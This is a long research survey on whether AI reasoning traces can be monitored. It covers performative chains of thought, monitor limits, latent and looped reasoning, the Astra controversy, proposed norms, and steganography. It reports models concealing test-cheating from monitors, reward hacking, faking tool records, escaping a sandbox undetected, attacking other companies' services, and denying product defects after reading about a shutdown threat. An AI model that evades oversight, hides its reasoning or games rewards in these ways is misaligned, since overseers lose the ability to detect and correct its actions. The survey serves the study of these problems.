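A chain of thought can also mislead an overseer about when the model settled on an answer. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) converted the model's activations into word probabilities after each written step. They counted the model as committed once the correct answer had a probability above 0.3, and checked whether the text had stated the answer by then. Alignment is the share of steps on which these two measures agree. If a model commits at step three of ten but writes the answer at step nine, the measures agree on steps one, two, nine and ten, so alignment is 40%.

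Across nine open models and seven sets of problems, the average was 61.9%. Individual results ranged from 92% for one model on a knowledge-heavy test to 4% for another on a planning test. In 58% of the mismatches, the model's commitment had already stabilised but the text continued. Replacing the text of such steps hardly changed accuracy, which suggests that much of this reasoning had no effect on the answer.

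Continuing to write after settling on an answer isn't necessarily dishonest. A person who guesses an answer early may go on to check it, and this measure would count her checking as a mismatch. But an overseer who reads "let me consider whether the session is still open" would be wrong to assume that the model is still undecided. Alignment also tended to be lower where writing improved accuracy most. This suggests that useful text may not be an accurate record, although the measure covers only the timing of the answer, not the truth of each step.

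### What the text must carry

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, work out how much a monitor could gain from reading. They write X for the prompt, Z for the chain of thought, O for the final output, and Y for the property the overseer wants to detect, such as whether the code tampers with a test. The gain, δ, is the accuracy of the best possible monitor that sees the prompt and the chain, minus the accuracy of the best possible monitor that sees only the prompt. They prove that

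0 ≤ δ ≤ √( 2 · I(Y; Z | X) )

Here I(Y; Z | X) is the mutual information between the property and the chain, given the prompt. It measures how much the chain reduces uncertainty about the property once the prompt is known. If it equals 0.02 (in natural-logarithm units), reading the chain improves even a perfect reader's accuracy by at most 20 percentage points, and if it equals zero, there is no improvement.

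A chain of thought can strongly affect the output and still be useless for monitoring. The information it carries about the output has two parts:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

The first part concerns the property, and the second concerns everything else about the output. Suppose a model skips a failing test half the time and, independently, names a variable either "session" or "sess". If the chain of thought reveals only the variable's name, all its information is in the second part, and a monitor can only guess whether the model skipped the test. So a hard task can force a model to write out its reasoning without forcing it to mention the misbehaviour, as with the diagnostic model that leaves out the patient's age.

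Anwar and colleagues saw this happen in small Qwen models that they trained on tasks with a built-in way to cheat. In one task, the grader accepted any negative number as the answer to a maths problem. The model learned to write what looked like genuine reasoning, with correct intermediate steps, and then give an answer that exploited the flaw, even though nobody had penalised it for revealing the cheat. An AI judge scored the trained models' chains of thought from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, meaning how fully they explained the route to the answer.

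| Task | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Short Python programs | 4.00 | 0.81 |
| Hard maths problems | 3.97 | 2.13 |
| Translating theorems into formal code | 4.00 | 0.98 |

These scores show that a chain of thought can be rated almost perfectly legible and still leave out most of what matters. They don't show how often larger models do this, because the models tested had about 7 billion parameters and the researchers designed the tasks to encourage it. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that training a model against a monitor can also lead it to conceal things deliberately.

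### What the reader must extract

Even informative text is useless to a monitor that can't interpret it. Anwar and colleagues divide the monitor's errors into two kinds. An information gap means the monitor can't predict from the text what the model will do, for example because the model uses words in a private sense. An elicitation error means the monitor would misjudge the output even if it were given the exact output. They expect elicitation errors to dominate for now, because current models are poor at hiding messages in their text.

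*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) measured how well monitors judge reasoning when nobody is trying to fool them. Three leading models wrote 237 step-by-step solutions to 79 hard physics questions. AI systems looked for the first false step in every solution, physicists independently did the same for 174 of them, and the lead author settled the disagreements. Eight AI monitors then read the solutions. The monitors' scores are balanced accuracies, which average the share of flawed solutions flagged and the share of sound ones passed, so guessing scores 0.5.

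Without the correct answer, the monitors averaged 0.637, and the best, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 0.844. With the correct answer, the average rose to 0.796, but a rule that compares only the final answers would have scored 0.888. The correct answer helped the monitors with solutions that had wrong final answers, but gave no measurable help with the 24 solutions that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning.

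The researchers then told the monitors that a solution's own wrong answer was the correct one. The monitors' rate of flagging these solutions was 66 percentage points lower than when they were given the true answer. Fable 5 flagged 83% of them when given no answer and 19% when given the wrong one. So a strong monitor may abandon a correct criticism because it is told that the conclusion is right. The errors were unintentional, and they undermined the argument for the answer in only two of the 24 cases. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how monitors behave than of how well they would catch a model that is trying to deceive them.

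### Why faithfulness and monitorability need separate evidence

Li, Ma and colleagues describe one case against blaming the text when a monitor fails, and one against trusting the text when a monitor succeeds.

The first is the code-security study in which a panel of AI judges did worse than a rule that always answered "correct". The researchers also removed a direction linked to the step "this code has a vulnerability" from the activations of the model that wrote the reasoning. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random directions. This is modest evidence that the stated step contributed to the verdict, but the panel still misjudged the reasoning.

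In the second case, the model sometimes switched to a wrong answer because the prompt claimed that an expert endorsed it. A monitor that read the chain of thought classified all 22 test cases correctly. But so did a rule based only on the final answer, and seven attempts to locate the claim's effect inside the network failed. The monitor's score was therefore no evidence that the chain of thought described the model's computation.

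They conclude that researchers should name the property they claim and the kind of text they examined, and mark each link (from computation to text, from text to answer, and from both to the monitor's verdict) as tested or assumed. Based on the evidence from the second case, a university could use such a monitor to flag answers that a claimed expert had swayed, in cases like those tested, but it could not show students the chain of thought as a record of how the model reached its answer. This confusion is common. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated them as a way to make a model interpretable.

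In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI measure monitors directly instead of using faithfulness as a proxy. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers publish four indicators: how natural the text is, how faithful it is, how well a monitor detects misbehaviour, and how much the monitor gains from the text. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none of them publishes all four.

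### Which tasks, models and misbehaviour the evidence covers

Most of these experiments use questions with known answers so that researchers can establish that a hint or a cheat changed the result. Much less evidence comes from agents that work for hours on open-ended projects. Simple detection tasks have also become too easy to be informative. According to *When "Just Read the Chain of Thought" Fails*, current language models already score at or near the maximum on existing monitoring benchmarks just by reading the text.

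The most reassuring results come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and newer models may behave differently. Sheffield and colleagues note that in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor than those of its predecessors. They can't say why, but they think a deeper architecture could plausibly have contributed.

The misbehaviour in these studies is mainly using a forbidden hint or exploiting a flawed test, and an overseer can often catch test exploitation without reading any reasoning. Shiromani and Richter (2026), in *A False Average*, found that actions alone revealed about 77% of the cheating on one benchmark, and that a monitor reading the reasoning was fragile on the rest. A high overall score can therefore hide poor performance in the cases where the chain of thought is the main clue.

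Monitors that check only actions also have weaknesses. In another UK AISI test that 凤凰网 describes, models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts their access, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

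Korbak and colleagues think that the most serious misbehaviour, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control, probably requires planning that the model would have to write down. They leave open whether that holds for every serious harm. As people hand over more high-stakes decisions, a model may be able to do damage without long reasoning. For example, it can approve the faulty login change by writing only the word "safe".

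## What does readable reasoning cost in performance?

Each word of reasoning a model writes out makes it slower and more expensive to run. A developer who gave up readable reasoning could let the model pass activations from one step to the next instead. Keeping the reasoning readable also means forgoing whatever the model would gain from that change.

### How much a token can carry

The case for a large gain starts with a calculation. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits. An activation of 8,192 16-bit numbers takes up 8,192 × 16 = 131,072 bits, so on paper it holds about 7,900 times as much as the token.

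That ratio overstates the usable difference, because activations hold less usable information than their storage size suggests. Engineers often round them to 8 bits with little harm, many of the numbers are correlated, and the next step can use only the patterns it has learned to use. Many steps also need very little information. If the next step depends on the fact that the session record stays on the server, ten tokens are enough to convey it.

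A transformer already passes a lot of information forward without writing it as text. As it produces a token, each layer can look back at what the layer below computed for every earlier token. Only results that must travel from a late layer back to an early one have to go through a written token. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that OpenAI's Astra got 77% of competition maths problems right when it had to answer immediately. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 after each problem raised its accuracy by about 12 percentage points. The numbers contain no information about the problem, so the improvement presumably came from extra computation that the model did in parallel while reading them.

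Real text also carries less than 16.6 bits per token, because much of it is predictable. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model's predictions of the next token are. A perplexity of 8 means they are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens, which is about three bits per token.

Text works worst when a model needs to track many tentative possibilities at once. Suppose the shop's model assigns 300 functions different probabilities of causing the login fault. Listing them all with their probabilities would take over a thousand tokens, while a single activation might hold a rough version of the whole list. But choosing a word rounds away small errors that could build up if the model kept passing activations along. Models can also learn written steps from huge amounts of human writing, while developers have no comparable examples of unwritten steps.

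### Two ways to reason without writing

Latent reasoning is multi-step reasoning that a model does in its activations without writing it as text. Researchers sometimes use "neuralese" for the extreme case, where a model does nearly all its thinking in activations that people can't read.

One method feeds the model's last activation back in as its next input, without turning it into a word. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues tried this in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024) with a system called Coconut. They started with a version of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, that wrote out its steps, and gradually replaced those steps with latent ones during training. Coconut got 34.1% of school maths problems right, compared with 42.9% for the same model with written reasoning, but used about a third as many steps. On logic puzzles that required searching through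 many branches, it got 97.0% right, compared with 77.5% with written reasoning. The researchers found signs that a latent step could keep several branches open, whereas a written step tends to commit to one. These results showed that the method could work, but not that it would help a large model.

The other method is recurrent depth, in which a model runs the same layers several times before it produces a word. A model built this way is a looped transformer. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) defines it as follows, where x is the input text, f is the shared block of layers and R is the number of loops:

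h⁽⁰⁾ = Embed(x)

h⁽ʳ⁾ = f(h⁽ʳ⁻¹⁾), for r = 1, …, R

output = Head(h⁽ᴿ⁾)

"Embed" turns the text into activations, each loop revises them, and "Head" turns the final version into scores for the next token. A block of four layers that runs eight times gives 32 layers of computation with the parameters of four. But each loop needs the previous loop's output, so R loops take R times as long as one. A standard implementation also needs R times as much memory to store the intermediate results it uses to process later tokens.

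Looping reduces how often a model must write. In the earlier 300-step program trace, a model that looped its layers three times might finish without writing anything. It would still produce a readable token after each set of loops, so the number of loops limits how much it can compute between tokens. Coconut has no such limit, because the model can take one latent step after another without producing a word.

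In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), Geiping, McLeish and colleagues showed that recurrent depth could work in a larger model. Their model had 3.5 billion parameters and a four-layer block that ran an average of 32 times during training. Its scores on reasoning tests improved as they increased the number of loops, up to roughly the computation of an ordinary model with 50 billion parameters. Whoever runs such a model can change the number of loops after training. That is convenient for users, but it also lets the operator make more of the model's reasoning unreadable.

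### Looped and ordinary models at equal compute

Looping adds depth without adding parameters, but running one block four times takes as much computation as running four different blocks once. A fair test therefore compares a looped model with an ordinary model of the same depth. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) made this comparison with 116 training runs. Every model ran 20 layers per token. The ordinary models had 20 different layers. The looped models had two layers at each end and a shared block between them, with either eight layers run twice, four layers run four times or two layers run eight times.

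They then fitted a formula for loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text that it hasn't seen:

loss = E + A · (N_once + r^φ · N_loop)^(−α) + B · D^(−β)

N_once is the number of parameters outside the loop, N_loop the number inside it, r the number of loops and D the amount of training text. The other symbols are constants fitted to the results. The important one is φ. If φ were 1, running a block r times would be as good as having r different blocks, and if it were 0, the extra runs would not help at all.

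They measured φ at 0.46. Since 4^0.46 is about 1.9, a block that runs four times is equivalent to about 1.9 blocks but uses as much computation as four. A looped model with 410 million parameters predicted text as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but took as much computation to train as an ordinary model with a billion. The looped models' disadvantage didn't shrink in a test with about 20 times the computation.

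So ordinary transformers, which rely more on written reasoning, were better at predicting text for the same compute. However, Schwethelm and colleagues report that in earlier comparisons at equal compute, looped models were behind on loss and factual knowledge but level or ahead on reasoning tests. This is plausible, because looping adds steps for reasoning without adding parameters for storing facts. The reasoning results are awkward for overseers, since reasoning is what they most want the model to write down. Schwethelm and colleagues also improved the looped design by giving the loops richer connections to one another, which raised φ to 0.65.

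Looping does better when something other than compute, such as training text, is scarce. *Loop Before You Leap* (2026) trained small models on limited text and tested their grammar. The looped model scored 76.2, and an ordinary 48-layer model that took the same compute to run scored 70.8. Deeper ordinary models fitted their training text better but did worse on grammar, which suggests that they were memorising the text.

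Adding loops to a finished model has had mixed results. In *There Is No Free Loop* (2026), Qwen3 models with a fixed number of added loops did worse than ordinary ones at equal compute, but letting the number vary helped. The survey *Looped Transformers* (2026) concludes that the benefits depend on which resources are limited and what one measures.

This evidence suggests that avoiding loops would make a model little or no worse at predicting text, but might make it worse at reasoning and would require more memory to store parameters. However, the published comparisons involve fairly small models, and a leading developer may have found a better method.

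### The Astra episode

On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* described a new technique that improved the performance of OpenAI's Astra model but meant that the model would reveal less of its thinking. According to Hashim's *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026), an anonymous source had identified the technique as recurrent depth. The Information also reported that this wasn't necessarily a serious problem in Astra, and that the worry was what would happen if developers adopted the technique and pushed it much further.

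Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". His fuller statement, in the LessWrong post *astra is hard to monitor*, was more qualified. He thought the recurrence seemed limited and that Astra would still depend on written reasoning, though less than before. He mainly worried that OpenAI or others would keep increasing recurrence until models reasoned almost entirely in activations.

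Greenblatt had in mind a case from July 2026, when several of OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. He took part in the investigation and said it relied heavily on the models' chains of thought. The models had also faked records of the tools they used. He argued that if they had been able to plan at length without writing, they could have built an elaborate false account of events and left no trace of the plan in their written reasoning.

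Other researchers objected to the precedent. *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be breaking one of the industry's few "redlines". Several experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

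Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied about four hours after the story appeared. He wrote that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", and that the depth of OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He agreed that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse, but said the reasons did not depend on changes in architecture. Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny using recurrence. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Axios, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, Astra wrote out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but the company had not intended this.

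Pachocki's figure reassured some critics. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the effects of advanced AI, had called the news "very bad if true" and now described the increase in depth as minor. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said that a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers did not worry him much, but that a gradual slide towards many loops would. The figure rules out a model that runs its layers a hundred times before each word. But because the comparison is with GPT-4, which dates from 2023, there could still have been a sizeable recent increase, such as the one Sheffield and colleagues suspect.

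Depth was a poor guide to how much Astra could do without writing. 凤凰网 reported that Astra solved 40-minute maths problems without any written working in a December 2026 test by the UK AISI. When the institute gave its first estimate of 30 minutes, it had warned that Astra might have seen some of the test problems in training.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a broader set of 37 tests to estimate the length of task that Astra could complete with a 50% success rate without writing out its reasoning. The first estimate was 2.5 hours, but it was unreliable because Astra got almost everything right on ten of the tests. The researchers then added ten imaginary tests with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, assumed that Astra would fail all of them, and got about 19 minutes. Their overall guess was 15 to 40 minutes. The same approach, without any imaginary tests, had given about 3 minutes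 for GPT-5.5. The exact number depends on assumptions, but the improvement is clear from individual tests. On one set of abstract visual puzzles, Astra scored 55% and GPT-5.5 scored 1%.

OpenAI attributed most of the drop in monitorability to greater intelligence and said that recurrent depth had only a small effect. *astra is hard to monitor* disputes this, arguing that the drop was much larger than earlier trends predicted, so something besides general ability must have changed. Possible causes include recurrent depth, the training data, and accidental pressure on the chain of thought. The post adds that OpenAI's explanation would be worse news if correct, because a company can remove recurrent depth from its next model but is unlikely to make that model less intelligent.

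OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), which Pachocki co-wrote, partly supports both sides. It found that lower perplexity after the first stage of training and some changes in architecture improve a model's reasoning without a chain of thought. It also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make a model better at controlling what its chain of thought contains. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but still concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

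This suggests that keeping reasoning readable means giving up more performance than the experiments on looping indicate. Lower perplexity means better prediction of text, which is the goal of the first stage of training. A developer could avoid loops and still lose some oversight with each better model. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of the same relationship. draganover also asks every leading developer to publish how its models' abilities without written reasoning change with perplexity, as OpenAI has done.

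### Measured costs of staying readable

Several other experiments have measured how much making text readable lowers performance. Each made a different kind of text readable and compared it with a different alternative, so the results can't be combined into a single figure.

| Method | What the experiment compares | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for reasoning in one language (2025) | The same model trained with and without the reward | Slightly lower accuracy in coding, about the same in maths |
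| Prover-verifier game (2024) | Training for correct answers that are easy to check, and training for correct answers alone | About half of the gain in accuracy |
| Smaller model that reasons longer (2025) | Two models of similar ability, one small with long reasoning and one large with short reasoning | More compute for each answer |
| Ordinary layers in place of loops (2026) | Models with equal depth and equal training compute | None in text prediction, possibly some in reasoning |

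*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the first method. DeepSeek trained a model to reason mainly through rewards for correct answers, and the model began to mix languages in its chain of thought. The company then added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, this kept the reasoning in one language but slightly reduced performance. The benefit is also small, because a mixed-language chain is already fairly easy to read with translation software, and the reward does nothing to make the reasoning more complete or more honest. The method is also a mild case of what Korbak and colleagues warn about, because it rewards a chain of thought for how it looks.

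Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tested a more ambitious kind of readability in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They found that training a model only to get school maths problems right made its solutions harder for people to check. They then trained a large model, the prover, against a smaller one, the verifier. The prover earned rewards for convincing the verifier, using correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, and the rounds repeated.

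Although no person had taken part in the game, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions as training progressed, and worse at judging the sneaky prover's. The helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained purely for correct answers, a loss the researchers called a "legibility tax". The experiment used old models and simple problems, so the loss may be larger or smaller in current systems. It also concerned only the solution shown to the reader, not the reasoning that led to it. A developer could avoid the loss by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution clearly. That would help someone check the answer, but they would learn little about why the first model chose it.

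Finally, whoever runs the model has to supply extra computation. Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that a small model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor because it puts more of its work into text. They called the extra computation a "monitorability tax". As an invented example, suppose the large model uses 5 units of computation per thousand tokens and needs 2,000 tokens to review the login change, while the small one uses 1 unit per thousand and needs 12,000. The shop would need 12 units instead of 10, a tax of 20%.

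This seems worthwhile for routine work, since the shop can afford it and the small model has already proved capable. But the method fails on the hardest tasks, because no smaller model can match the best one there, however long it reasons. Those are also the tasks where an overseer is least able to check the answer herself.

### Why the cost is hard to bear alone

A developer that keeps its models readable bears the whole loss in performance, but part of the benefit goes to everyone else. Suppose two companies are considering a technique that improves performance but hides reasoning. A company that adopts it alone takes 2 units of business from the other. Each time a company adopts it, both companies also lose 1.5 units each, because AI incidents become harder to investigate and the public trusts the industry less.

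If neither company adopts, both get 0. If one does, it gets 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and the other gets −3.5. If both do, the business gains cancel out and each gets −3. Each company does better by adopting, regardless of what the other does, but both would prefer that neither had.

The outcome changes if more of the damage falls on the company that adopts. If that company suffered 2.5 units of damage instead of 1.5, it would be worse off adopting, whatever its competitor did. Micah Carroll, who works on safety at OpenAI, expects something like this. *astra is hard to monitor* reproduces his argument that monitoring will soon limit how fast responsible developers can move, because nobody wants a very capable model that can do serious harm undetected. The post adds that careless developers would eventually hit the same limit, since few customers would use a system that had become unreliable, but that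 this might happen too late to prevent serious harm. I think that delay matters more in the short term, because a faster model attracts customers straight away, while an incident that nobody can explain may come a year later or happen to someone else.

Restraint is even harder because companies rarely publish their architectures, so each has to guess what the others are doing. That is why Pachocki worried that a misleading report could start a race by itself. Dean Ball, who also works at OpenAI, complained that people were arguing over technical claims on social media with almost no reliable information. He called for independent experts to inspect developers' architectures and report to the government and the public.

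### Proposed norms and rules

The industry had already agreed on a norm that bears on recurrent depth. In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI helped to found, published an issue brief on chain-of-thought monitorability. The brief recommends that developers prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning, at least until methods for reading activations offer similar insight. It also recommends that they publish tests of monitorability, avoid training chains of thought to "look nice", and consider monitorability when choosing algorithms and data. For example, a developer might turn down a change that makes a model slightly more capable but much harder to read.

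Developers have a lot of discretion under the norms. The recommendation on architecture applies only "all else equal", and other considerations may override it, so OpenAI could use a limited amount of recurrence without clearly breaking it. The brief also does not recommend that companies publish their models' raw reasoning, since public attention might push them to clean it up. That is reasonable, but it means outsiders have to rely on the companies' own reports.

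Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki co-wrote Korbak and colleagues' 2025 paper, which asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers report some of this information to the AI Office, which supervises such models. The regulator can then learn that a model has become harder to monitor with less guesswork, but the reports don't by themselves limit how much monitorability a developer may give up.

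*Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) goes further, arguing on legal grounds that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability and that developers should not gain new capabilities by making AI harder to scrutinise. It starts from the incidents of 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI agents' attack on the software service RubyGems, and a false tip that Anthropic's agents sent to a real police department. The Hugging Face investigation supports this concern. Records of a model's actions can show that it broke into a computer, but investigators also need to know whether it was following a mistaken instruction or pursuing its own plan. In the Hugging Face case, they relied on the model's chain of thought to find out.

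Some researchers doubt that readable reasoning deserves this much protection. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called it too fragile to serve as a long-term safeguard, and thought it a mistake to coordinate the whole industry around it. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that developers shouldn't break a useful tool that nothing can yet replace just because it will eventually fail. They disagree mainly about what else developers could achieve with the same effort. If methods for reading activations were nearly ready, developers could spend their time better on those. Greenblatt doubts that these methods will be strong enough within a year, and Nanda calls the chain of thought the best current tool for safety.

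Even people who want a binding rule would have to decide what it should measure. A cap on depth would be fairly easy to state, and an inspector could check it against a model's design. It would prevent extreme forms of latent reasoning, but it would not stop unwritten reasoning from improving as perplexity falls. A cap on how much a model can do without writing would address that directly, but it would depend on tests that aren't yet precise. The same results for Astra gave estimates of 2.5 hours or 19 minutes, depending on what the researchers assumed about untested tasks.

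## Can text that looks readable carry a hidden meaning?

Requiring a model to reason in text helps an overseer only if the words mean what they appear to mean. Words can lose their ordinary meaning during training because nothing rewards standard English. If training penalises a model for admitting to a behaviour in its reasoning, the model can learn to stop admitting it but keep doing it. A model may also deliberately hide its reasoning inside text that appears to say something else, which is called steganography.

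Commercial models have drifted without anyone training them to. The evidence on pressure comes mostly from training runs that researchers designed to produce it. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) reports that nobody has yet observed a commercial model encoding its reasoning in text that appears to be about something else.

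### Words that lose their ordinary sense

In 2025, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, described leading models using words in ways that look unnatural to human readers. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The unintelligibility is ours* quotes "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" from OpenAI's o3 model. The commenter doubts that this is efficient shorthand, since shorthand would hardly repeat a word, and thinks o3's style drifted because nothing constrained it. The problem has continued, and *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* notes that when OpenAI recently published the reasoning of some misbehaving agents, it printed "plain-language interpretations" beside the original text.

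Drift is harder to notice when the sentences look normal than when the text is visibly strange. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) gives an example from a small model's working on a school maths problem about grooming a dog. The model refers to the cost of the grooming as the cost of the dog. Someone skimming the text would see ordinary English and misread it.

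Measurements of how often reasoning becomes illegible have varied. Emmons and colleagues had an AI judge score the legibility of chains of thought from five 2025 models, using hard questions that the models had answered correctly. Average scores ranged from 97.3% for Qwen3 235B to 99.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and no chain of thought scored below 50%. The judge marked text down for repetition and convoluted structure, not strange vocabulary. It had reliably marked down text that the researchers garbled on purpose, but such a judge could still miss a familiar word used with a new meaning.

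Another 2025 study, by Jozdien, found much worse legibility in DeepSeek-R1, with an average illegibility score of 4.30. In *r1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist ran the same code on the same 100 science questions but used a different company to host the model. The average fell to 2.28, and the share of chains of thought scoring 7 or more fell from 20% to zero. The model also gave more correct answers, and its error rate on the questions that had originally produced the worst gibberish fell from 78% to 48%. The original host had probably been running a damaged copy of the model. Jozdien found this convincing and conceded that some of the paper's claims lacked good evidence, but pointed out that a model might still use text that people can't read.

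### Why training allows drift, and whether preventing it costs accuracy

Sullivan and Koller explain drift by comparing two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate written examples, including the reasoning in them. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it earns a reward whenever its final answer is correct, whatever it wrote on the way. They define language drift as

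LD(π) = average over prompts x of KL( P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) )

P is the probability that people would write a particular piece of reasoning and answer, and π is the model's probability of writing it. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two match and grows without limit as the model's probability for something people do write approaches zero. Sullivan and Koller prove that training a model to imitate people keeps drift below a fixed limit, and that drift has no such limit when only the answer is rewarded.

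They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and conclude that it may be impossible to improve monitorability without hurting performance. The theorem doesn't establish that much, because by its definition a model drifts whenever it is more accurate than people, even if it reasons in perfect English. Suppose people answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time. A model that matches them can have zero drift, but one that is right 99% of the time has a drift of at least 0.14, one that is right 99.9% of the time has at least 0.37, and one that is always right has infinite drift.

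Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can lie entirely in the answers. They argue that if a model writes human-like reasoning and then correctly answers a problem people can't solve, its words must have changed meaning. But a model could also write a correct argument that nobody had thought of, in words that everybody understands. Experiments could measure how much accuracy a developer loses by insisting on such words, though theirs did not.

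Their experiments do support the idea that models drift when they have to learn something new. The researchers trained three small models on school maths, then asked other models to guess each final answer from part of the reasoning. Llama and Gemma could barely solve the problems before training, and their reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after imitation. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and its reasoning was about equally easy to follow either way. Even copies of Llama or Gemma that had gone through the same reinforcement learning with a different random seed struggled to follow each other's reasoning, so a developer can't assume that such a copy will make a good monitor. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, though, and their text never became as strange as o3's.

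### What happens when training penalises the text

Suppose the shop trains its model to repair faulty code, and gives it 1 point whenever the tests pass. An honest attempt succeeds 30% of the time, while tampering with the tests always succeeds. A monitor reads the reasoning and deducts 0.8 points if the model writes that it is tampering. Honest work now earns 0.3 points on average, open tampering earns 0.2, and tampering without mentioning it earns 1. The penalty makes honest work score higher than open tampering, but the model still earns the most by tampering silently.

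Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known experiment on this effect in 2025. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, cite it among the studies in which reading the chain of thought caught substantially more than reading outputs alone. But when the OpenAI researchers trained a model against a monitor that read its reasoning, the misbehaviour continued and the reasoning no longer revealed it. Schulz and colleagues note that the experiment did not show that the model needed the missing reasoning to misbehave, so it may have stopped writing down its plans, without hiding them in the text.

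Anwar and colleagues produced a severe case by rewarding a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for passing visible programming tests and evading a monitor, then choosing a version that was especially good at concealment. This version cheated on 86% of the problems, and the monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating. Its chain of thought often described a general solution, while its program hard-coded the expected test results.

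A model may respond to such a penalty by giving up the behaviour, finding other words for it, or doing the reasoning in its activations. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025) used a very simple monitor that searched for forbidden words, and the models learned to reason without them. The title includes the word "steganographic", but Schulz and colleagues classify the result as encoded reasoning because the models did not disguise their reasoning as text about another subject.

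A model can learn to conceal its reasons from text about being watched, even without a reward for concealment. In an experiment that Anwar and colleagues reproduced, a model was trained on invented documents that taught it to hide product defects from customers. Further documents described a monitor and a threat to shut the model down if its reasoning revealed the concealment. None of the documents contained examples of disguised reasoning. The model still learned to deny defects in 56% of the relevant conversations, and a monitor reading its reasoning caught only 40% of the denials. Ordinary training text also discusses being watched at length.

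### Reasoning hidden inside other text

In 2023, Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt described a model that uses its written reasoning to work on one topic while the text appears to be about another. Schulz and colleagues adapt their definition and distinguish this ability, steganographic reasoning, from two simpler ones. In steganographic messaging, a model hides information it already has. In encoded reasoning, it works step by step in a form that people can't read, without hiding that the text is encoded. Steganographic reasoning combines the two and is harder because the model has to write innocent-looking text, store each intermediate result in it, and read that result back to compute the next one.

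They tried to bring out all three abilities through worked examples, reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. Models learned messaging and encoded reasoning with every method. On most tasks, models learned steganographic reasoning only from supervised fine-tuning, where it took between 2.4 and 20 times as many steps as messaging, and some models never learned it. In one reinforcement learning run, a model mastered messaging within about a hundred steps. After 760 steps of training in steganographic reasoning, it recorded 69% of the intermediate results correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The first results in each sequence were right and the later ones were close to chance. This suggests the model was computing a few steps in its activations and writing them down, without using the text to reason.

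One task was an exception because its answer is repetitive and leaves the writer many arbitrary choices. GPT-5.5 learned steganographic reasoning on this task from examples alone and solved 92% of the hidden problems, compared with 46% when it had to answer without any working. Schulz and colleagues also tried a more realistic reward, based only on the final answer to the hidden problem. A model with 35 billion parameters stayed at chance, but one with 397 billion reached 100% within 30 steps, using an encoding that the researchers had described to it but did not reward.

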